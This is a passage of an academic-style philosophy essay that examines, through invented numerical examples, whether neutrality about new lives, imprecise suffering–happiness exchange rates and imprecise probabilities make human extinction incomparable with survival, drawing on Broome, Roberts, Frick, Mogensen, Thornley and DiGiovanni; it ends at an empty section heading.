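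The pill also affects whether killing is permissible. If the last generation live out their lives without having children, exactly the same people exist as in a violent extinction, but they are better off, so the outcome is better on every valuation. Maximality therefore forbids a violent extinction wherever a peaceful one is available, even if the violent one is no worse than a long future. However, this does little to restrain someone who wants to hasten extinction. A person who could start a deadly pandemic usually cannot get everyone else to stop having children, so the peaceful option is not available to them and does not rule out the pandemic.

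Roberts's own view more directly separates killing people from not creating them. Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and that someone who never exists can miss out on a benefit. But under Roberts's "loss distinction thesis", a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists at some time in that outcome. In a violent extinction, the losses of the eight billion people who die early therefore count, but the losses of people who are never born do not. Survival can then be better than mass killing without also being better than childlessness, which is probably what most people with the neutral intuition wanted.

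Roberts's view also survives a common criticism. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek object to arguments by Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Frick that assume nobody can be harmed by never existing. Roberts does not need that assumption. Roberts accepts that existence can be better for someone than never existing, but denies that this kind of loss makes an outcome worse.

Roberts counts extinction as neither better nor worse than survival, other things equal, only if no available outcome is better still for the additional people. This restriction deals with Broome's example of adding someone at level 5 when level 6 was possible, because that person bears a loss in an outcome where they exist. But few people's lives go as well for them as they could have. When the restriction isn't met, Roberts allows that adding happy people can make things worse, although it may be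 possible to relax the restriction. The comparison between survival and extinction can therefore depend on better futures that never come about.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports that Frick's more recent work also makes betterness depend on which options are available. This could block the two-step argument for incomparability, since that argument relies on an outcome nobody can choose, in which everyone now alive soon dies and a hundred trillion people follow. Mogensen objects that outcomes can also arise without anyone choosing them. It is hard to see why one world should be no worse than another when they arise naturally, but worse when somebody can choose between them. The objection matters for extinction in particular because an asteroid could cause it, not only a human decision.

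### Warming, war and the loss of ordinary comparisons

Neutral lives can also cancel the badness of smaller catastrophes. Broome cites research by Tamma Carleton and others which finds that, in a pessimistic scenario, climate change will be killing about seven million people a year by 2100. Climate change will also alter the number of people who ever live, because young people who die would have had children and grandchildren, and because others will have to migrate, for example in Bangladesh, where ten million people live within a metre of sea level. Broome does not predict whether the number will rise or fall, but he expects a large change, because nothing in human demography seems to bring a population back to its earlier path. If that change is greedily neutral, Broome concludes, global warming is "probably not bad, but neutral."

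The conclusion is only probable, because it depends on how many people die, how much they lose, how many lives warming adds or prevents, how good those lives are and how wide the range is. The invented figures used for extinction give a sense of scale. Seven million deaths a year for a century, at a loss of 30 units each, add up to 21 billion units. If the lives affected are at level 15 and the range is again 0 to 20, warming stops being worse once it leads to 4.2 billion fewer people over the rest of history, or 1.4 billion more. Both numbers are tiny compared with a hundred trillion. Steele thinks that Broome assumes a strongly person-affecting version of neutrality, and that other versions are less greedy. Steele also doubts that extra lives will always offset present losses in real choices, and uses climate change as the example. Whether they do is partly a factual question, but the arithmetic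 suggests that if the future is long, a relatively small change in population would be enough.

Some critics of longtermism have nevertheless relied on neutrality to defend common-sense priorities. Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, and *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, eds., 2025) contains arguments on both sides. *The New Moral Mathematics* (Setiya, 2022) criticises the version in a book by MacAskill. Setiya illustrates the longtermist reasoning with a choice between saving a million people today and reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million. If extinction would prevent eight trillion lives, the reduction saves eight million lives on average, so a utilitarian would let the million die. Setiya answers that extra lives do not in themselves make the world better. If they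 count for nothing, the reduction gives only a one-in-a-million chance of saving the eight billion people now alive, which is 8,000 lives on average, so saving the million is far better.

But incomparable lives still count for something. Suppose the eight trillion people are at level 15 and each valuation weighs outcomes by their probability. Saving a million people from early death is then worth 30 million units on every valuation, while reducing the risk is worth about 120 million at c = 0 and about −40 million at c = 20. Since reducing the risk is worth more than saving the million on some valuations and less on others, neither option is better. Neutrality means that the longtermist can't demand that we let the million die, but Setiya also loses his reason for saying that we must save them.

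Steele makes a related objection to another of Setiya's comparisons. Setiya says most people agree that world peace is better than the death of 99 per cent of humanity, which is better than extinction. Longtermists think the second gap is much larger, because humanity could recover from the loss of 99 per cent. Steele replies that neutrality does close that gap, since the two catastrophes are plausibly incomparable. But then world peace and extinction are plausibly incomparable too, even though peace would be an enormous gain for people alive today and the added people would have excellent lives.

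With the same numbers as before, it is difficult to rank even peace against the death of 99 per cent of people. The deaths cost about 238 billion units. If peace led to 48 billion more future people at level 15 than the catastrophe did, the catastrophe would rank higher on the valuation at c = 20. In a future of a hundred trillion people, that difference is about a twentieth of one per cent, and nobody could predict the future population so precisely. A theory that cannot rank peace above the death of almost everyone does not support the judgments that Setiya used it to protect.

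Steele does not conclude that neutrality is false. In a seminar abstract, Steele argues that neutrality shares an important feature with longtermism, since people deciding what to do for those now alive must still consider how many others will live later. Steele thinks anyone who wants to resist longtermist demands should question the empirical assumptions behind them, such as whether anyone can do much to change the far future. Steele developed the argument in "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë’s Additions*, a student's response on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the chapter distinguishes an unbounded neutral range from a moderate one that ends not far above zero. It objects that nobody can apply the moderate version without knowing how well people in the far future will live. This is a real difficulty,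 since in the table a change in average welfare from 15 to 25 decides whether extinction is worse. But the moderate range still has an upper limit, and if future lives would be above it, survival is better even if nobody can show that they would be.

*Puzzles for Everyone*, a reply to Setiya on the same forum, objects that under unrestricted neutrality a utopia is no better as a prospect than a barren rock. The reply treats this as more repugnant than the Repugnant Conclusion that neutrality was supposed to avoid. It mentions that a limited range would let wonderful lives improve the world but would still leave utopia incomparable with a vast population of barely good lives. The reply expresses hope for a theory that ranks utopia higher, perhaps one on which extra lives add less value as the population grows. It also objects that a good enough party for existing people could more than make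 up for the extinction of everyone who would have come later. That would be true if future lives counted for exactly nothing, but the objection is less successful against greedy neutrality. On the critical-range formula, a long future at level 15 outweighs any ordinary party at c = 0, so a party followed by extinction is not better than survival. But it is not worse either, so it is permissible under maximality.

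### Other reasons to want humanity to survive

Many people who are neutral about happy lives accept the procreation asymmetry, on which adding a miserable person makes the world worse but adding a happy one does not make it better. Mogensen discusses Nils Holtug's argument that this asymmetry favours extinction. Any future large enough to matter would include some miserable people. Their misery would count against that future and the happiness of the others would not count in its favour, so it would be better if nobody had children.

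Mogensen replies that the argument needs a bad thing and a neutral thing to add up to a bad thing, which defenders of the asymmetry already have reason to deny. An example adapted from Tomi Francis illustrates this. A world contains one person at wellbeing level 5, and two people are added at level 1. If such lives are neutral, the original world is not better than the enlarged one. Lowering one of the added people to −1 and raising the other to 5 is plausibly an improvement, since one loses 2 while the other gains 4. The original world is therefore not better than this final world either, even though the only difference between them is that the final world has an extra happy life and an extra miserable life.

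The extinction formula gives a similar result for whole futures. It uses only average welfare, so if 99 per cent of future people were at 16 and one per cent at −85, w would be just under 15 and survival would remain incomparable with extinction. With a range that starts at 0, extinction could be better on every valuation only if average future welfare were negative. Someone who gives suffering extra weight will not accept the average as a fair measure of a future that includes lives at −85, but the asymmetry alone does not establish that suffering deserves extra weight.

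So the asymmetry does not show that extinction is desirable. Survival might still be desirable for some reason other than the happiness of new people, but Mogensen argues that neutral lives can cancel gains as well as losses. If humanity's survival has some other value, the many happy lives that come with it might cancel that value. Extinction would then be no worse than survival, even if every future life were worth living.

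Frick (2014), in *'Making people happy, not making happy people'*, defends the asymmetry and argues that it is compatible with caring about human survival. In a later argument, as Fanciullo summarises it, Frick claims that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures are. Responding properly to something with final value involves being disposed to preserve it. On this view, people have a reason to keep humanity going that does not depend on more happy lives being good.

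To test Mogensen's point, suppose this value can be measured on the same scale as welfare, and call it F. Survival then beats extinction by B + F + N(w − c). With a hundred trillion future people at level 15 and a range that ends at 20, F has to be nearly 500 trillion for survival to be better on every valuation. That is about two thousand times what eight billion people would lose by dying early. Likening humanity to a canyon or a cathedral gives no reason to think it is worth that much, though someone might think so. If F is a fixed amount, it will be too small for a still longer future. If it grows with the number of people, it has to come to about 5 units for each future person, which would make every new life improve the world after all, at least at the top of the range. If the range has no upper bound, no finite F is enough.

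A fixed F would also be easiest to defend for a small humanity. With only ten billion future people at level 15, survival is better even without F, and preserving humanity might require only a modest number of survivors. But it is not obvious what has to be preserved. The essay *‘Humanity’* observes that people seem to think of humanity less as all living humans than as a sort of corporate entity, and that Frick leaves open what its survival consists in. If humanity is something like a culture, more people do not automatically mean more of it, so F need not grow as N does.

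Frick could reject the calculation. People who respond properly to a great painting do not first work out how much its survival adds to the value of the world, and their reason to protect it may not depend on that amount. If the reason to preserve humanity is similar, neutral lives cannot cancel it by making outcomes incomparable. But then letting humanity die out can be wrong even when extinction is no worse than survival, so we must reject the rule that a choice is wrong only if it is worse than an alternative. A duty not to kill would conflict with this rule in the same way.

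## What if suffering and happiness have no precise exchange rate?

Someone who thinks that every happy life makes the world better can still doubt that humanity's future will be worth having, because it will also contain suffering. At the end of the last book he published in his lifetime, Derek Parfit asked whether the good in all of future history will outweigh the bad. As Mogensen recounts, Parfit leaned towards yes, but claimed only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Nobody knows how much people and animals will suffer, and even a perfect forecast might not settle the question, because there may be no exact fact about how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

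### Peas and jelly

Thornley bases the doubt that suffering and happiness have a precise exchange rate on everyday trade-offs. A trip to the dentist is worth it to prevent tooth decay, but getting up at four in the morning and walking to work is not worth it to save a £2 bus fare. An intermediate case is a child who must finish a hundred peas before having a jelly for dessert. The child knows what both taste like, so more information about the food would not settle whether the jelly is worth the peas. Eating the peas for the jelly may be neither worth it nor not worth it, and that may still be true if a parent removes one pea.

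This has the same form as the small-improvement argument about careers, except that the gap is between a good and a bad within one life. It also has the same limits, because if the gap is only vagueness, it is unsettled whether both choices are permissible. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) finds it plausible that there are also gaps between whole populations, and cites Parfit among those who have defended them.

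Thornley's weights run from 0.4 to 0.6 for happiness, with the rest going to suffering. On these weights, a life with 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering scores 1 at the lower end and 2 at the upper end. A life with 10 units of happiness and 6 of suffering scores 0.4 and 3.6. Neither life is better, and adding a little happiness to the second would not make it better than the first. But many other pairs have the same ranking on every weighting. One life is always better than another if it has more happiness and no more suffering, or less suffering and no less happiness.

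Whole populations can also be incomparable in this way. A life with 9 units of happiness and 9 of suffering scores 1.8 at one end of the range and −1.8 at the other. Enough such lives will have a higher total than any paradise on the first weighting and a lower total than any hell on the second. *Papers in Population Ethics* (Thornley 2023) gives the example of a Purgatory that is no worse than Heaven and no better than Hell. Thornley finds this hard to believe, but finds the alternative just as hard to believe, since it implies a boundary between good and bad lives so sharp that two hangnails' worth of pain can move a long, turbulent life across it. A long human future like this Purgatory would also be incomparable with no future at all.

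### Opposite policies permitted, inaction forbidden

An example shows what an imprecise rate implies for action. Suppose that if humanity survives, the future will contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. Let λ be the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering, so the future is worth 100 − 40λ. If every λ from 1 to 4 is admissible, that value ranges from 60 at λ = 1 to −60 at λ = 4, and is zero at λ = 2.5. Extinction counts as 0. If nobody does anything, humanity survives with probability 0.8. For each λ, the expected value is the value of the future multiplied by the probability that humanity survives.

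| Option | Probability of survival | Suffering if humanity survives | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 40 | 48 | −48 |
| Make survival more likely | 0.9 | 40 | 54 | −54 |
| Make survival less likely | 0.7 | 40 | 42 | −42 |
| Reduce future suffering | 0.8 | 39 | 48.8 | −44.8 |

If only the first three options are available, maximality permits all of them. Making survival more likely is best when λ is below 2.5 and worst when it is above, and the reverse holds for making survival less likely. Doing nothing ranks between them, except at exactly 2.5, where all three tie. This is a reason to wonder whether doing nothing should count as permissible.

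The fourth option removes one unit of suffering without changing the probability of survival or the amount of happiness. It is better than doing nothing on every valuation, so doing nothing is now forbidden. But it is not better than making survival more likely, which scores 54 at λ = 1, or than making it less likely, which scores −42 at λ = 4. Under this imprecise exchange rate, someone may therefore work to save humanity or to end it, but may not do nothing.

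Whether it is permissible to make survival less likely depends on how much good the same person could do by other means. If the fourth option, reducing suffering, cut suffering to 38, it would score 49.6 and −41.6, making it better than making survival less likely on every valuation. Any cut of more than 1.875 units would have the same result. A cut of more than 7.5 units would also rule out making survival more likely, leaving reducing suffering as the only permissible option. These results assume that the work against suffering has no unforeseen effect on humanity's chances of survival.

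The example also leaves out the harm to people whom extinction kills. If that harm were worth more than 60 units on every valuation, survival would be better even at λ = 4. Maximality would then forbid both making survival less likely and doing nothing when one could make it more likely. As with critical ranges, though, a harm of fixed size matters relatively less the longer the future is, because the totals of happiness and suffering grow.

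The range of λ matters even more. Thornley's weights of 0.4 to 0.6 correspond to values of λ from 1.5 down to two thirds. The future in the example has 2.5 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, so on those weights it is clearly good, and trying to prevent it is clearly wrong. Thornley offers the weights only as an illustration, and the size of a "unit" of happiness relative to a "unit" of suffering depends on the scale we choose. But on any scale, a defender of hastening extinction needs at least one admissible rate at which the suffering in the future outweighs the happiness. People with suffering-focused views and their critics disagree about whether any such rate is admissible.

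### Views on which suffering comes first

Some philosophers put no upper limit on λ, or reject the idea of an exchange rate altogether. Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that the goal should be the least avoidable suffering for all. Read as a theory of value, this is negative utilitarianism, on which one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering in total. (Mogensen notes that Popper later disowned this reading.)

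The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart, who in 1958 imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little if they go on living, so negative utilitarianism seems to imply that using the weapon would make the world better. Mogensen, following Simon Knutsson, replies that killing all human beings would not minimise suffering if animals went on suffering without them, so the argument works only for the extinction of every being whose life can go well or badly.

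Other suffering-focused views have different foundations. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding 2020) discusses two ideas in separate chapters. The first is that happiness is just the absence of suffering, which leaves no positive good to set against suffering. The second is that it is wrong to create happiness if doing so requires suffering. Someone who accepts only the second idea can agree that happiness is good in itself and still refuse to create it if another person must suffer for it. The child with the peas is not a counterexample to this position, because the same child gets the jelly.

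Knutsson (2024) takes the most uncompromising position, which is that positive welfare does not exist, nothing can counterbalance a life that goes badly, and the best possible population is an empty one. He draws on older work that he thinks population ethics has neglected. Wolf ranked outcomes first by how much misery they contain, and used other principles only to break ties. Fehige compared a person whose preferences are all satisfied to a full barrel. The barrel can lose water but can't become any fuller, so a single frustrated preference makes a life slightly worse than no life at all.

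Knutsson's position does not make every policy permissible. It forbids trying to increase happiness at the expense of more suffering, including by enabling more beings to exist, so it also forbids preventing extinction for the sake of future happiness if more suffering would result. Knutsson leaves open how much society should spend on preventing extinction, along with other questions about conduct. In the essay, Knutsson does not set out to argue for these views. Knutsson thinks that disagreement in population ethics comes mainly from differing judgments, and that it is almost no argument against a view that most people find it implausible. That is a fair defence against an appeal to popularity, but it gives people who find happiness valuable no reason to change their minds.

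Giving suffering absolute priority also supports hastening extinction less than it may seem to. In the example above, making survival less likely reduces expected suffering from 32 units to 28. Cutting future suffering from 40 units to 35, while leaving the probability of survival at 0.8, achieves the same reduction and preserves more happiness, so at every finite λ it is better than making survival less likely.

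### Mogensen's argument from shared premises

Mogensen examines a more limited view, without endorsing it: some lives are so terrible that adding even one of them makes the world worse, however many good lives come with it. What makes the argument interesting is that its premises appeal to people who have no special sympathy for suffering-focused ethics. The two main ones are:

- Some number of lives of unrelieved agony is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
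- However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough lives at any given level below zero along with them makes things worse than adding nobody.

The argument also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that betterness is transitive, and that people who are the same in both outcomes make no difference to how the outcomes compare. It then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that one life of agony were at least as good as some number k of slightly bad lives. Then two lives of agony would be at least as good as 2k slightly bad ones, three would be at least as good as 3k, and so on, which would eventually contradict the first premise. So one life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
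2. By the second premise, adding some good lives and enough slightly bad ones is worse than adding nobody.
3. Replacing all those slightly bad lives with a single life of agony makes things worse still, by step 1. So adding the good lives and one life of agony is worse than adding nobody.

Anyone who thinks value is imprecise will reject the assumption that all populations are comparable. But only step 1 uses that assumption, and giving it up does not help much. The other assumptions still imply that adding some number of lives of agony makes things worse, however many good lives are added with them. Mogensen suggests ten billion as a reasonable figure, and cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10^28. Ten billion is one in a billion billion of that total. Even a single life of agony would prevent the addition from being an improvement, so extinction would be no worse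 than a future containing one such life.

Someone more cautious might weaken the first premise and say only that the lives of agony are incomparable with a large enough number of slightly bad lives. Mogensen shows that this leads to a similar result. With enough slightly bad lives, adding them along with the good ones is worse than adding nobody. If adding the good lives and the lives of agony were at least as good as adding nobody, it would be better than adding the good lives and the slightly bad ones. The lives of agony would then be better than the slightly bad lives, which contradicts the weakened premise. So wiping out all sentient life at once would not be worse than letting the future go ahead with that many lives of agony, however blissful the rest of it was.

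This argument supports a permissive view of extinction without relying on a critical range. Critics can reject either of its two main premises, but each denial has a drawback. Thornley's view conflicts with the first premise because it allows only a finite range of exchange rates. Every valuation in that range gives mild suffering some weight, so enough lives containing only the pain of a hangnail would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Many people find that as hard to accept as the conclusion it avoids.

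Mogensen sees more promise in denying the second premise. Welfare might have a deep dimension, involving things like autonomy and meaning, and a trivial one, where any difference in the deep dimension takes precedence over any difference in the trivial one. The best human lives would then outweigh any number of only slightly bad lives. Mogensen applies this to chickens raised for meat, of which the United States produced nearly nine billion in 2007. If their lives are only slightly bad, whether they outweigh the good in human lives could depend on this premise alone. But the idea doesn't help if the future contains enough deeply bad lives.

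In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. Some citizens walk away when they learn the truth, and many readers sympathise. Mogensen thinks that readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child, not to the total value of the city, so the story does not directly support the conclusion. If the child lived in a distant country and the city did not depend on her suffering, but saving her would still destroy it, Mogensen would no longer judge that she must be saved. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, objects that some suffering is far worse than the child's, and that destroying a city involves other bad things. A fairer test would start with nobody in existence and ask whether to create both the city and the tormented person.

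The same comments address the drawback that Mogensen considers greatest, that the view seems to make extinction desirable. The view compares terrible lives only with good ones, so killing and violations of rights could still be as bad as a terrible life. Humanity might also end up reducing suffering, for instance by abolishing it among animals. And if humanity went extinct because everyone chose not to have children, it is less obvious that this would be bad at all. These replies make it harder to justify violence by appealing to the priority of suffering, though the second depends on whether humanity actually reduces suffering.

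### Is reducing the risk of extinction good on balance?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to answer that factual question in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They assume that the far future matters, that welfare adds up across beings, and that extra lives are good if their welfare is positive and bad if it is negative. Most of the expected value or disvalue then lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle space, because those futures contain the most beings.

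Projecting today's world into space does not settle whether the outcome would be good. In their model, the result is positive if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives more weight to small wild animals. Their case relies more on an argument about motives. Future agents will have powerful tools and will probably want things that we would value on reflection or be neutral about. They are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. So if they can shape the world as they want, they should produce more good than harm.

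Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that if humanity died out, another civilisation or an uncontrolled artificial intelligence might settle space instead, perhaps with worse results. Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to prevent lesser catastrophes and encourage cooperation. They conclude that on most views that judge actions by their consequences, such efforts are positive in expectation, with assessments ranging from neutral to extremely positive. They accept that the motives argument is weaker for someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, since spreading life increases suffering even if it increases happiness more.

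Critics deny that the value is robustly positive. One of them, DiGiovanni, now doubts that anyone can compare the overall effects of such strategies at all (*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, 2025), but the original objection is narrower. It starts from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which follows if value is total happiness minus total suffering. For any world of people in perfect bliss, a world with a vast number of people in torment is better if it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has a reason to take seriously the view that some suffering cannot be outweighed. On that view, a future with far more happiness than suffering may still be bad. A finite but imprecise exchange rate does not avoid the conclusion, because enough small pleasures outweigh the torment at every admissible rate.

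The critics also dispute the forecast. The agents who dominate the future may be those most eager to spread life, and they could spread suffering without wanting to. Even a one-in-a-million chance that humanity's descendants will establish wildlife on a million planets like Earth, or simulate it on that scale, adds one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering in expectation.

The possibility of another civilisation doesn't automatically favour survival either. Suppose that human settlement of space would be bad, that someone else would settle it with probability p if humanity died out, and that their settlement would be x times as bad. Extinction is then worse than survival only if p times x is greater than 1. If p is one quarter, for example, their settlement must be more than four times as bad as ours. But when this condition holds, the prospect of replacement can remove the permission to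 hasten extinction altogether. In the earlier example, suppose that extinction had an even chance of leading to a civilisation with 100 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. Extinction would then be worth 0 at λ = 1 and −150 at λ = 4, compared with 60 and −60 for survival, so survival would be better at every rate in the range.

The critics' practical advice resembles the fourth option in the table. They recommend prioritizing making the future better for those who will live in it, and especially preventing its worst suffering, over trying to raise or lower the probability of extinction. They firmly oppose trying to cause extinction, because an attempt would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, betray people who have other values, and risk catastrophes that leave the survivors worse off. Someone who accepts these reasons has grounds not to hasten extinction even at the highest values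 of λ.

*Axiological Cluelessness* argues that we may know little or nothing about whether the long-term future is good on balance, and that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities. Such ignorance does not by itself make options incomparable. Someone with a single exchange rate between suffering and happiness, and a precise probability for every forecast, could still rank every policy by expected value, however little confidence they had in the result.

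## Do imprecise probabilities widen the set of permitted options?

Some philosophers doubt that our evidence supports a precise probability for every forecast. If it doesn't, two policies can be incomparable even when the value of every outcome is exact. Under maximality, adding probability functions to the set, like adding valuations, can make more options permissible but never fewer.

### Beliefs without a single number

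*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) compares two coins. You know that the first is fair, but you know only that the second has a chance of landing heads between 0.05 and 0.95. Everyone agrees that your confidence in heads should be 0.5 for the fair coin. You could also get 0.5 for the second coin by averaging its possible chances, but the philosopher James Joyce objects that this treats every chance other than 0.5 as if you had reason to rule it out. He thinks your beliefs should instead correspond to a set of probability functions, one for each possible chance of heads.

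The two states of mind permit different choices. Suppose a bet pays £11 if the coin lands heads and costs £10 if it lands tails. At a probability of 0.5, the bet is worth 50p on average, so you should take it. For the mystery coin, the bet is worth −£8.95 at one end of the set of probabilities and £9.95 at the other, so maximality permits you to accept or decline. Raising the prize to £12 doesn't change this, just as a small rise in salary did not settle the choice between two careers.

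New evidence can fail to settle a question in the same way. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, imagines someone who cannot say whether a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk, and knows that nearly 34,000 people have signed a letter calling for one. If the number rises to 40,000, the case for a pause becomes slightly stronger on every probability function in the person's set, but the functions may still disagree about the pause. Someone who had started with a single probability of exactly 50 per cent would now have to favour it.

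An imprecise belief, represented by a set of probabilities, differs from an exact but shaky estimate. A forecaster who says 0.5, with wide error bars and a plan to revise it after more research, still has a number to calculate with today. On this view, the evidence does not determine a correct probability, so the set is not a range of guesses about one. DiGiovanni concedes that the set's exact endpoints will usually be arbitrary too, but thinks that a set misrepresents the evidence less than a single number would.

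### Malaria nets and wishes

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies this model to a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, and Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the nets saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that these figures do not show that a donor who cares only about doing the most good is obliged to pay for nets.

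The argument depends on counting every consequence of an action, however distant. In a story that Mogensen repeats, a boy named Johann Kühberger saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Distant consequences make up most of the difference in expected value between two actions, because the future is so long. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. This makes survival worth at least 10^16 lives, so a donation that saved one child but raised the risk by more than one part in 10^16 would do more harm than good on average. Bostrom's estimate adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, which someone who is neutral about new lives would not do. But if their neutrality is greedy, they can't ignore those lives either.

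Mogensen then argues that the evidence doesn't settle the direction of the long-run effects. Saving children may enlarge the population, but parents may also have fewer children once they expect them to survive, and studies differ on how far the two effects offset each other. A larger population may put more strain on the natural world, but it may also produce more inventions. Healthier children may speed up economic growth. Each of these changes probably affects the risk of extinction a little, but nobody knows whether it raises or lowers that risk.

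If evidence this ambiguous calls for a set of probability functions, the set may include one on which Make-A-Wish does more expected good. Maximality then permits the donor to give to either charity.

The width of the set is the hardest part to establish, and Mogensen admits to having no proof. Joyce has a counterexample to the rule that the set should include every chance the evidence leaves open. An urn contains coins in pairs, where each coin biased towards its grey side is matched by one equally biased against it. If you draw a coin at random, its chance of landing grey could be almost anything, but your confidence in grey should be exactly 0.5. There is no agreed replacement for the rule, so Mogensen appeals to the intuition that our evidence about the far future is ambiguous enough to justify a wide set. The intuition has some support, since the reasons for thinking that nets raise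 or lower the risk of extinction do not come in matched pairs like the coins.

Adding more charities could change the result. If the nets do badly on one function because they increase the population, a family-planning charity might do better on that function than either of the original two. E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish if, on each function, at least one charity beats it, even if it is not the same charity each time. Maximality forbids it only if a single charity beats it on every function. Mogensen is unsure whether any family-planning programme is reliable enough, and free enough of side effects, to beat Make-A-Wish on the function where the nets do badly.

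The argument also casts doubt on comparisons that seemed clear when only value was imprecise. On Mogensen's premises, a programme to prevent extinction that wastes half its money may no longer be clearly worse than one that spends that half on curing the sick, because curing the sick also has unpredictable long-run effects. Mogensen suspects that work aimed directly at preventing extinction is not required either, because there is little evidence that it succeeds.

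Imprecise probabilities alone do not make it permissible to hasten extinction by effective means. Releasing a deadly pandemic makes extinction more likely on any reasonable probability function. If extinction is much worse than survival on every function and every valuation, releasing the pandemic is worse than not releasing it. For the release to be permissible, the imprecision would have to extend to whether survival would be good. Mogensen is himself inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, and presents the argument as a challenge that nobody has yet properly answered.

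### Outcomes nobody has thought of

*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that Mogensen understates how little we know. It mentions important considerations that nobody has discovered yet, and the possibility that aliens would settle space if humanity did not. DiGiovanni makes the undiscovered considerations central. On this view, we can't even list the outcomes that matter, let alone assign them probabilities.

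DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, gives the argument three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for the sake of the overall good, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh every consequence, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and no reason to expect a tie either.
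3. Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions.

It follows that impartial concern for the good never justifies preferring one action to another. Other considerations, such as honesty or compassion, still can.

Our understanding is coarse partly because the outcomes we can name are too broad. In DiGiovanni's example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures where machines turn everything within reach into paperclips and others where they leave humans one per cent of it. Someone might give the first version a weight of 0.8 or 0.2, with no good reason for either. There are also outcomes that nobody has imagined. DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume these cancel out just because we don't know which way they point. Each new discovery is evidence about what remains undiscovered, and our discoveries so far are not a fair sample, because people tend to notice possibilities that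 interest them or that make their own plans look good.

DiGiovanni considers research on controlling AI systems, which might change the probability that misaligned AI takes over and settles space by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. The figures are deliberately arbitrary, but the research could raise the probability because AI companies that adopt control measures might become complacent. Even if the research lowered the probability, its value would be uncertain, because it is unclear how much better it would be for humans to settle space. DiGiovanni therefore distinguishes doubt about whether an intervention achieves its aim from doubt about whether the aim is good. Only the second could help to excuse an effective attempt to end humanity.

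The third premise is very strong, since one pair of actions that we can rank would refute it. DiGiovanni accepts that we can often rank actions by their effects on ordinary goals. No plausible probability function makes wandering blindly into the road safer than using the pavement. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, argues that it is unclear where our understanding becomes too coarse for us to trust a best guess, and that in at least some contrived cases we can still knowingly promote the impartial good. Greaves and MacAskill dispute how wide the set of probability functions is. They doubt that any reasonable function implies that efforts to reduce the risk from AI save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire. The efforts could backfire, but that does not show that the functions disagree about every pair of actions.

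### Combining the two kinds of imprecision

DiGiovanni calculates a strategy's expected value for every pairing of a probability distribution with a list of values. This method can combine imprecise forecasts with an imprecise exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

Suppose that if humanity survives, the future will be either good, with 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, or bad, with 40 of happiness and 60 of suffering. Let p be the probability that it is good, and let λ again be the exchange rate. Then:

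Expected value of survival = p(100 − 20λ) + (1 − p)(40 − 60λ)

Extinction counts as 0. The numbers are invented.

| Probability of a good future, given survival | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | 60 | 32 |
| p = 0.5 | 30 | −10 |

If an option makes survival ten percentage points more likely and has no other effect, its advantage over doing nothing is a tenth of the number in the table. For someone who is sure that λ is 1 but has an imprecise p, the advantage is 6 or 3, depending on p, so the option is better than doing nothing. For someone who is sure that p is 0.8 but has an imprecise λ, the advantage is 6 or 3.2, depending on λ, so the option is still better. But if both are imprecise, the set also includes the bottom-right cell, where the option is worse than doing nothing by 1. Then neither the option nor doing nothing is better than the other. If the only remaining alternative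 is to make survival ten percentage points less likely, maximality permits that too, although either kind of imprecision alone would have ruled it out.

This depends on which precise value we start from. Someone who was sure that λ is 2 would have found the options incomparable as soon as p became imprecise. But the table shows that two ranges can together remove a ranking that each preserves when paired with a favourable precise value. To avoid this, we would have to exclude the bottom-right cell while keeping the others. That seems hard to justify, because p is about what will happen and λ is about how to weigh it, so a pessimistic forecast is no reason to reject a high exchange rate.

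As before, counting the harm to the people whom extinction would kill could restore the ranking. If that harm is 15 units on every valuation, survival is ahead by 5 even in the worst cell. But if the set also includes a p of 0.3, survival is worth −38 at λ = 2, and 15 units are no longer enough.

### Can evidence favour some functions over others?

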